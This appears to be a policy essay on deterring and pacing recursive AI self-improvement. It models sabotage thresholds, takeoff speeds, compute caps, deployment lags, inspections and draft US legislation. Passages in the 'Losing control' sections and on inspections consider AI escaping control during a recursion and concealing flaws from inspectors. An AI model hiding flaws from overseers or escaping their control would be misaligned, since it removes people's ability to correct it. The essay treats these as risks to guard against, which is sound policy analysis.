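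Even in a slow takeoff, a state faces pressure to strike early if it will soon lose the options that would harm it least. Suppose that missiles would remain effective for an average of twelve months, but covert sabotage for an average of only one. The attacking state loses 2 units of value from a covert strike and 40 from a missile strike, and either works 80% of the time. If it waits a month, it probably still has time to act, but there is more than an even chance that it will have only missiles left. Its threshold for covert sabotage is about 7%, compared with 24% if both methods lasted equally long. Better security could therefore provoke the attacks it is meant to prevent, if rivals can see it coming and it takes months to complete.

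## Slow progress and the case against a single bright line

If full automation only doubled the pace of AI research, a rival that needed four months to respond would probably have plenty of time to do so, and to try other things first. Full automation would still be the moment when people stopped directing the research. But the main reason for threatening sabotage at that point instead of later is that it would be the last chance to prevent a decisive advantage, and that would no longer be true.

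### What a rival gains by waiting

A government facing a fast takeoff may not know whether a recursion has begun, while one facing a slow takeoff might be certain that it has and still not know whether it will produce a decisive advantage. The strike-or-wait threshold also covers this second kind of doubt, if p is the chance that the recursion, left alone, would produce such an advantage. A year of watching should reduce the doubt considerably, because it should show whether the developer's models are pulling away from everyone else's.

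To show how tempting such attacks are, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But the Americans had years to think about it and did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States could tolerate this partly because its own arsenal was much larger, an advantage that a state falling behind in AI would not have.

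Waiting also gives a rival time to copy. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly released models trail the best closed ones by four months. If research runs twice as fast, that lag equals eight months of progress at the old pace, and if it runs ten times as fast, more than three years. A developer running a recursion would probably keep its newest models to itself, which would lengthen the lag.

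If r is below 1, the lead can shrink even without copying. Suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so r is 0.8, and two countries automate their research six months apart, with efficiency initially growing at a rate of 2 a year. The leader's software is 2.6 times as efficient as its rival's when the rival automates, but only 1.7 times as efficient four and a half years later. In the earlier example, where r was 1.6, the leader's software became about 100 times as efficient as its rival's within a year of the rival automating.

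An early strike therefore prevents less harm in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, but the attacker loses just as much by striking. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, a tenfold speedup added four and a half years to the lead and a doubling added six months. If H, the harm from letting the leader go ahead, is 100 in the tenfold case and grows in proportion to the added lead, it is only about 11 in the doubled case. A strike that works 80% of the time then prevents about 9 on average. A government that would lose 10 by striking should not strike even if it is certain about the recursion. The real difference in harm may be larger, because a small lead might not seriously harm a nuclear-armed rival.

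Developers can make the same calculation, so a threat to strike over a modest speedup is hard to believe. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Few governments would consider such an attack over a doubling in the pace of research. METR measured roughly that speedup at Anthropic while people still directed the research. Delaney notes that influential people in China appear more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they remain skeptical, recursive self-improvement in the United States might not alarm them much.

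Rehman and his RAND colleagues describe the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reject that description and regard sabotage as self-defense. Their view is easier to accept when a rival is about to become unstoppable than when its lead has grown from six months to a year. The threat of small covert attacks remains believable however fast AI progresses, but a developer might put up with such attacks.

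### The gradual view

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes the most developed current case that AI will change society gradually. An earlier version of the case, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan described AI's transformative effects as occurring "over decades".

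In the new essay, which announces a research nonprofit, they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of social change more than progress in capabilities will. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs also need clinical trials, which take years because of regulations and safety risks. They don't treat such delays as permanent and want researchers to ask, for instance, what prevents computer simulations from doing more of the testing.

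They favor many defenses against AI's risks, and call resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, "the most neglected component today". They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so defenses cannot depend on keeping AI scarce. Frelinger and Mueller, who approach the problem through military strategy, reach a similar position. Their "rideout" plan would prepare the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by developing ways to counter fast-changing AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. RAND's Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it is more resilient. None of these measures requires anyone to recognize a recursion or threaten to sabotage it.

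Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for early warning of it. They also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. But they doubt the usual evidence on automated AI research, because most tests of AI's research ability use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those and on open-ended work. In one of their projects, frontier agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them.

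Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper did pass peer review, though at a workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower. Both results concern AI that will soon be out of date, so they are weak evidence about the systems that would carry out recursive self-improvement. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) likewise argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff, though Lambert still expected a year or more of rapid progress. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much automation speeds up research, not whether it does.

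Slow change across society does not guarantee a long response window. Getting new drugs to patients involves regulators, companies, hospitals and doctors, but a decisive advantage might need only one laboratory, one military cyber unit and a leader willing to skip some rules. Human and organizational delays would still lengthen B, the time needed to build the means of defeating rivals, though probably less for a cyberattack than for missile defense.

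### A modest speedup that lasts

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that even if improvements are not explosive, a recursion could be fast enough to outpace rivals, and the first mover's advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

They are right if the rival cannot follow, perhaps because it has too few chips. A leader that starts six months ahead and works at a steady three times the old pace will be six and a half years ahead after three years, a bigger lead than the five years in the earlier tenfold example.

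But the lead takes three years to build, and the rival can watch it grow by two years every year. If the rival waited until the lead reached two years, it would start to respond after nine months. If its sabotage took four more months to take effect, the lead would by then be about 2.7 years. This might well be early enough, although covert sabotage might no longer work. A lasting advantage is therefore a good reason to respond to a growing lead, but not necessarily as soon as the last human researcher leaves.

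Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also describe a case in which a slow recursion still causes a crisis. An American superintelligence project outpaces China and keeps control of its recursion, but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The global balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the project as a severe escalation because it was a bid for dominance. A declared red line at recursion could make this reaction more likely.

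### Losing control slowly

A recursion could also escape human control, whoever is ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider this "highly likely and the default" if people start a full-throttle recursion with the best existing safeguards. Developers would have to control the first step with unreliable tools and could not repeatedly test the later steps at full scale without risking disaster. Chan and colleagues warn that as people leave the research, they lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them.

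Narayanan, a leading gradualist, expects no sudden jump in progress but largely agrees about where the danger lies. He thinks the work that people still do is essential to staying in control, and that this control could break once AI runs the whole process. He calls that closed loop a more important and practical target for regulation than computing power. He would draw a line in about the same place as MAIM's advocates, but as a rule for regulators to enforce.

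Slow progress also makes loss of control easier to catch, if people use the time. If a thorough check takes six weeks and each generation takes three months to build, inspectors can finish before the next generation exists, but if each generation takes two weeks, three more will exist by the time they finish. However, there may be nobody checking a recursion, and extra time may not reveal a flaw that the AI is good at concealing.

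The danger of passing on a flaw also depends on the number of generations, not the number of months. If each generation has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody catches, the chance of at least one such flaw in ten generations is 40%, whether they take a year or a decade. If slower progress lets people catch half of these flaws, the chance falls to 22%. But progress may be slow because each generation improves little, and then it takes more generations to reach the same ability. With 20 generations, the chance is back to 40% even if people still catch half the flaws.

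Control can also erode so gradually that nobody raises an alarm. In another scenario from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors have done so, people lose the skills to take those decisions back, and eventually switching the systems off would cost too much. Slow progress gives this time to happen. A red line at recursion would do little to prevent it in the wider economy, though a rule that kept people in AI research would at least preserve some of their expertise.

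Fear of losing control can justify a line at any speed, but it is a less convincing reason for immediate sabotage. If a rival thinks a loss of control would be ten times as bad as a defeat, H is 1,000. A strike that does 10 units of harm to the striker and works 80% of the time is then better than never striking if the chance of losing control exceeds 1.25%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

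A government that believed there was a double-digit risk of disaster would therefore want to stop a recursion however slow it was. If the recursion was slow, the government could first show its evidence to the developer, who would suffer from the same disaster and might agree to stop. This is much less likely to work with a developer who wants a monopoly and expects to get it.

### Agreeing on a line before anyone knows the speed

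Nobody will know how fast a recursion is until it has started, and by then there may be no time to agree on rules. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want it to be common knowledge that each side is ready to sabotage, so that neither misreads an attack on an AI project as the start of a wider war. This requires both sides to have the same threshold in mind. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot negotiate often settle on whichever option stands out, which he called a focal point. The point at which no people are left in the research stands out, unlike a speed threshold such as three and a half times the former pace.

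This is a good reason to discuss the line now, but a slow takeoff would make it hard to maintain, because no jump in results would show that a developer had crossed it. Rivals would face a worse problem if a developer crossed the line openly and its progress merely doubled. They would have to start a dangerous conflict over a small speedup, or back down and make their next warning harder to believe. The more firmly they had committed themselves to sabotage, the harder this choice would be.

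### Between too late and too early

A red line at recursion is most useful when rivals have enough time to respond but not enough to wait. Let D be the time a rival would need to learn whether the recursion was dangerous. If the rival waits that long, its response takes effect at T + D instead of T. Responding at the crossing therefore makes the difference only if

T < W < T + D.

If a response takes four months to work (T) and the evidence takes a year to arrive (D), the window for responding (W) has to be between 4 and 16 months. A shorter window closes before any response can work, and a longer one leaves time to wait for the evidence and still respond.

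When W is uncertain, let a be the chance that an immediate response is in time, and b the chance that a response after waiting is in time. Responding at once costs C whether or not the recursion is dangerous. A rival that waits pays C only if it is dangerous, but its sabotage is less likely to arrive in time. With e and H as before, responding at once is better when

p > C/(C + eH(a − b)).

In the table, W follows an exponential distribution, C is 10, H is 100, and sabotage that arrives in time has an 80% chance of working.

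| Average window | Immediate response in time | Response after a year in time | Chance of danger needed to justify responding at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | Under 1% | 87% |
| 3 months | 26% | Under 1% | 33% |
| 9 months | 64% | 17% | 21% |
| 24 months | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| 60 months | 94% | 77% | 42% |
| 120 months | 97% | 88% | 58% |

The earlier strike-or-wait threshold kept falling as the window shortened because that calculation assumed a strike would come in time. With the response lag included, even an immediate response is nearly useless when the window is very short.

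At the slow end, the table overstates the case for the red line because it keeps H at 100. If H falls to 11, as in the doubled-pace example, a 60-month window requires an 87% chance of danger, the same as a one-month window with H at 100. A slow recursion is also less likely to be dangerous, so the actual chance falls as the required chance rises. Resilience also raises the required chance at every speed. If better defenses halve the harm, the required chance for a nine-month window rises from 21% to 35%.

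With 30% as a rough cutoff, the middle band runs from an average window of about three months to one of about two and a half years. The band depends heavily on how well rivals have prepared. If T is 12 months, the requirement is at least 33%, even at the most favorable average window of about 17 months.

Several takeoff estimates fall inside the band, including Forethought's 4 to 12 months, the nine months in Kokotajlo and Lifland's original forecast, and Chan and colleagues' 17 to 19 months. Bostrom's estimate of days or weeks is shorter than the band. Ho and Whitfill's estimates, once adjusted for a fixed supply of chips, are longer than its upper limit. The AI Futures Project's later forecast extends on both sides of that limit, with up to a 40% chance of more than three years.

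But these estimates cover only U, the time to superhuman AI. If the leader then needed three years to build missile defenses and could not protect its project sooner, a nine-month takeoff would give a window of almost four years, well outside the band. A government could therefore expect a fast takeoff and still have good reason to wait.

Uncertainty about speed weakens the case for a line at recursion among people who expect a middling speed, and strengthens it among people who expect a very fast or very slow one. A government that gives equal weight to average windows of 1, 9 and 60 months needs a 36% chance of danger to justify responding at once, compared with 21% if it is sure of nine months. A government that is sure of 60 months needs 42%, but if it allows a one-in-three chance that the average is nine months, it needs 32%. Gradualists who admit they could be wrong about speed therefore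 have more reason to want the line than their best guess suggests.

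## Red lines that depend less on the speed of takeoff

If the red line is at recursion, whether a rival can respond in time depends on the takeoff speed, which nobody knows. An earlier line can remove that dependence if it precedes the recursion by at least as long as the rival needs to respond. Suppose a rival needs four months to respond, and the window for stopping a recursion after it begins averages one month. If the rival starts responding when the recursion begins, it has a 2% chance of acting in time. If the line comes three months earlier, the chance is 37%. If it comes four months earlier, the rival is certain to act in time, because its sabotage takes effect by the time the recursion begins.

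An unprepared rival that needed two years to respond would need a two-year margin. But a wider margin means that more of the ordinary work on AI crosses the red line.

### What an earlier line forbids

States could draw the line slightly earlier, at the development of models capable of running a recursion. David Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, doubts that this would work. Frontier models tend to improve at many things at once, so a developer that wants a better programming assistant will probably also get a better AI researcher. Developers can't predict how good a new model will be even at one task, such as finding flaws in software. They can also add abilities after the main training run, so a model that looks harmless at first might not be harmless a few months later. To be safe, the ban would have to cover almost every new frontier model.

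Abecassis prefers a much earlier red line, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in the datacenters that frontier AI needs. Rivals could monitor either from outside. He acknowledges that such a line would prevent advanced AI instead of steering it, and would delay some of its benefits. The margins in the table are rough judgments.

| Line | Likely margin before a recursion | Ordinary work it forbids | What a rival can see from outside |
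|---|---|---|---|
| New plants for advanced chips | Years, unless existing chips are enough | Most growth in AI services of every kind | Construction and equipment orders |
| Large new datacenters | A year or more, unless existing ones are enough | Many large training runs and much service to customers | Buildings and power lines |
| Models able to run a recursion | Months | Almost every more capable general model | Little |
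| The recursion itself | None | Only fully automated AI research | Very little |

Existing chips are a serious problem for the two physical red lines, because a software-only recursion needs no new hardware. A ban on new chip plants would leave existing chips running. To regain the margin, states would have to limit how developers use the chips they already own.

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a limit of this kind in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and only a set share could go to capabilities research. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

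Such a cap has little effect on ordinary users, and it should slow research more once AI is doing the work. Under Tadepalli's formula for Anthropic, cutting research computing from 64% to 15% of the total roughly halves the pace of research if people supply the labor. If AI supplies the labor, the cut reduces the labor too, because the AI runs on the same chips, and the pace falls to less than a quarter of what it was.

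But a developer could break the cap very quickly, probably within days, by moving its chips from customers back to research. A country without a chip plant, by contrast, needs years to build one. So although the cap slows developers that comply, rivals would have almost no warning if one stopped complying.

Even if earlier lines are only a fallback, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, states would have to choose them in advance, because a recursion that proved too fast to stop would leave no time to draw another line. They would also have to allow for AI assistance shortening the time between the earlier line and a recursion. If a developer normally needs eight months to get from one to the other, and AI assistance doubles its pace, rivals would have only four months to respond.

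### Limits on speed

States could also slow AI progress after the red line is crossed. Ord lists several possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement, including limits on how much capabilities may increase per month and enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels. If a decisive advantage requires five years of progress at the old pace, a developer working ten times as fast gets there in six months. Under a legal limit of twice the old pace, it would need two and a half years, no matter how fast its AI could go. If the developer obeys the limit, rivals no longer have to guess the takeoff speed.

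Such a limit is hard to enforce because nobody can measure the pace of progress well. Even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so an inspector could hardly prove that a developer's pace last month had exceeded a limit of 2. Pauses at fixed capability levels raise a similar problem, since somebody has to decide when a model has reached the level.

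A compulsory wait before developers use a new model for research is easier to check, because it depends mostly on dates. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes lags from freezes. Under a three-month lag, developers may use a model for AI research only if it is at least three months old or no more capable than models that old. Under a freeze, they may not use any model above a chosen level of capability. The paper finds caps on research computing about as good as lags or freezes, or slightly better. Its ideal policy combines a cap with a lag, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more lasting benefits.

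### Fourteen days per generation

Anthropic has adopted a short lag as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models' capabilities. Amodei has also proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. To show how little the promise achieves, he assumes that once a recursion takes off, AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. The table shows how long six generations would take with a full wait before each one, counting a month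 as 30 days.

| Time to build each generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 18 months | 21 months | 30 months | 36 months |
| 3 days | 18 days | 3.4 months | 12.6 months | 18.6 months |

A 14-day wait adds 12 weeks in both cases. If each generation takes three months, the wait makes the recursion only 16% longer, and rivals probably had enough time anyway. If each takes three days, the recursion becomes almost six times as long. A rival that needs two months to respond could then act in time, but one that needs four would still be slightly late. A fixed wait therefore helps most in very fast takeoffs that rivals could not otherwise stop.

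The table overstates the effect because older models keep working during each wait. In the earlier growth example with an immediate eightfold jump, software becomes 2,150 times as efficient in just over two months. If the AI workforce never stops working but must run on software at least 14 days old, the same gain takes about four months. Without the eightfold jump, the rule lengthens the time from 18 months to about 20.5.

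The delay also depends on which models the rule covers. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, so a series of small improvements to an existing model might not trigger the wait. Lifland calls his estimate of the delay from a 60-to-90-day wait generous because it assumes the wait covers every incremental improvement.

A company that waits alone falls behind its competitors. Six waits of 14 days would delay it by 12 weeks, which could be its whole lead according to the figures from Amodei that StanislavKrym quotes. If the law required the wait, American companies would be on equal terms, but six waits of 60 to 90 days would take 12 to 18 months, which could use up their lead over China too.

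*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can slow down without giving up its main advantage, which is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, not a lead of a few months. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. These are good reasons to think that a short wait would set the United States back by less than the length of the wait. They are weaker reasons for waiting several years, since export controls might fail in that time.

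### A recursion under joint supervision

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not want the standoff to last for decades. They think it could end with states allowing a slow recursion under multilateral supervision. Rivals would then respond only to a recursion that escaped supervision. Supervisors could notice a breach quickly, and the fear of monopoly would fade if every participant received the results. They also mention joint off-switches, which would let states stop a project together without attacking it.

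However, a participant might leave and take the latest models with it. Like Iran with its partly enriched uranium, a state that left late would have less work remaining, so the others would need to respond faster as the project advanced.

A more modest agreement would keep each side's datacenters vulnerable. Similarly, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the superpowers' missile defenses so that neither could escape retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest a formal understanding not to fortify datacenters. This would lengthen H, the time a leader needs to put its project out of reach, at least for physical attacks. It would not help if the leader could defeat its rivals quickly, and it could hardly forbid a company to fix flaws in its software.

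### Inspections and the circularity problem

Inspections shorten the response lag but leave the window unchanged. Suppose a rival needs four months to respond and spends ten weeks of that on detection. If inspectors cut detection to about a week, the lag falls to two months. With a window that averages three months, the chance of responding in time rises from 26% to 51%. With a window that averages one month, it rises only from 2% to 14%, so inspections alone cannot make a red line at recursion reliably enforceable in a very fast takeoff.

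Chan and colleagues recommend standardized reports on the automation of AI research and suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies. They compare these auditors to the inspectors that the American nuclear regulator stations at power plants. But a report to the US government doesn't shorten China's response lag unless the US government shares it with China. Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest international norms for reporting early warning signs.

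Companies will object that foreign inspectors could learn their secrets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest having an AI examine a project's code and commands on site, then report only whether the facility is creating a forbidden model. They describe this as speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI.

In a longer version of the compute proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) ask companies to log every job their chips run, and explain that the same logs could be used to verify deployment lags. They admit that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant a company could hide 6% of its chips, it might still be able to run a recursion on them. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, so 6% of them could do the work of 1.2 million,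 though few chips would be left for experiments.

Governments could shorten the decision stage by arranging consultations in advance. They might agree, for example, that officials will meet within two days of a serious alarm and that the suspected project will stop until they finish. Without the stop, the talks would use up the time left to act. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads, which would make this promise easier to keep. But the Institute for Security and Technology warns that there are no agreed signals even for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring, so governments would first have to settle what counts as an alarm.

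Abecassis calls it circular to rely on the threat of sabotage to persuade a state to let its rival's inspectors in, since the threat itself depends on inspections. His solution is to threaten other assets, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, until the state agrees to inspections. He says this seems unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and warns that any transparency gained this way would need careful checking.

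The circle may be easier to break than he suggests, because even an unreliable threat gives an innocent state a reason to accept inspections. In the earlier example, a state that might be attacked by mistake had an expected loss of 20, so it would do better to accept any inspection that removed this risk and caused a loss of less than 20. A state hiding a recursion would be more likely to refuse, and its refusal would give rivals useful evidence.

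Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe deterrence as "an organic pathway toward cooperation", with inspections gradually supplementing espionage and sabotage. This could work, but only if the process begins well before a recursion does.

Domestic law could also break the circle, because a government may require outside evaluators out of concern about its own companies' AI, even if no rival is threatening it. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence has encouraged similar steps across the industry.

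### Leaving the line vague

Hendrycks and Khoja accept inexact red lines, and they see precision, deliberate ambiguity and continuing dialogue as different ways to influence a rival's sense of risk. They also point out that tax law, one of the few areas of law that avoids vague standards, is particularly fragile.

Ambiguity about where a red line lies can stop a developer from advancing right up to it. Suppose a laboratory can automate its research in ten steps, gaining 10 from each, and would lose 100 if a rival sabotaged it. If it knows that the rival will act at the tenth step, it stops at the ninth. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to act at any step from the sixth to the tenth, the sixth step carries a 20% chance of losing 100. That expected loss of 20 exceeds the gain of 10, so the laboratory stops at the fifth. The rival gains four steps of margin without announcing an earlier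 line.

This works only if both sides have roughly the same range in mind. A laboratory that expects no response before the ninth step will take the sixth in good faith, but its rival may see it as a deliberate challenge. Talks or early acts of sabotage could correct such misunderstandings, but both take time. If one round of signaling takes three weeks, the chance that the window closes in the meantime is about 6% for a window that averages a year and 50% for one that averages a month.

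American policy on Taiwan, which Abecassis uses as an example of deterrence, suggests a safer kind of ambiguity. The United States leaves open whether it would fight if China invaded, but everybody would recognize an invasion. States could similarly agree as precisely as they can on what counts as a recursion, while leaving open how they would respond to one.

### Limits on capability growth in American law

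The draft SAFE AI Act would let the American government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on November 19, 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since published a discussion draft.

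Congress is considering two other major proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three proposals would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models, and none is law. Requiring approval before release would not be enough to control a recursion, because a developer could run one on models it never releases.

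Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative projections that AI will be able to automate AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028, so the limits could arrive too late to slow the first recursion. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has set an earlier deadline for a narrower measure, giving frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

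These measures would apply in the United States, but deterrence also depends on what China does. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably also require an agreement with China.

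Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow down every company except a favored one. A foreign rival would similarly worry that a government enforcing a speed limit could exempt its own secret project. To rely on the longer window, the rival would need to verify that the limit applied to government projects too.
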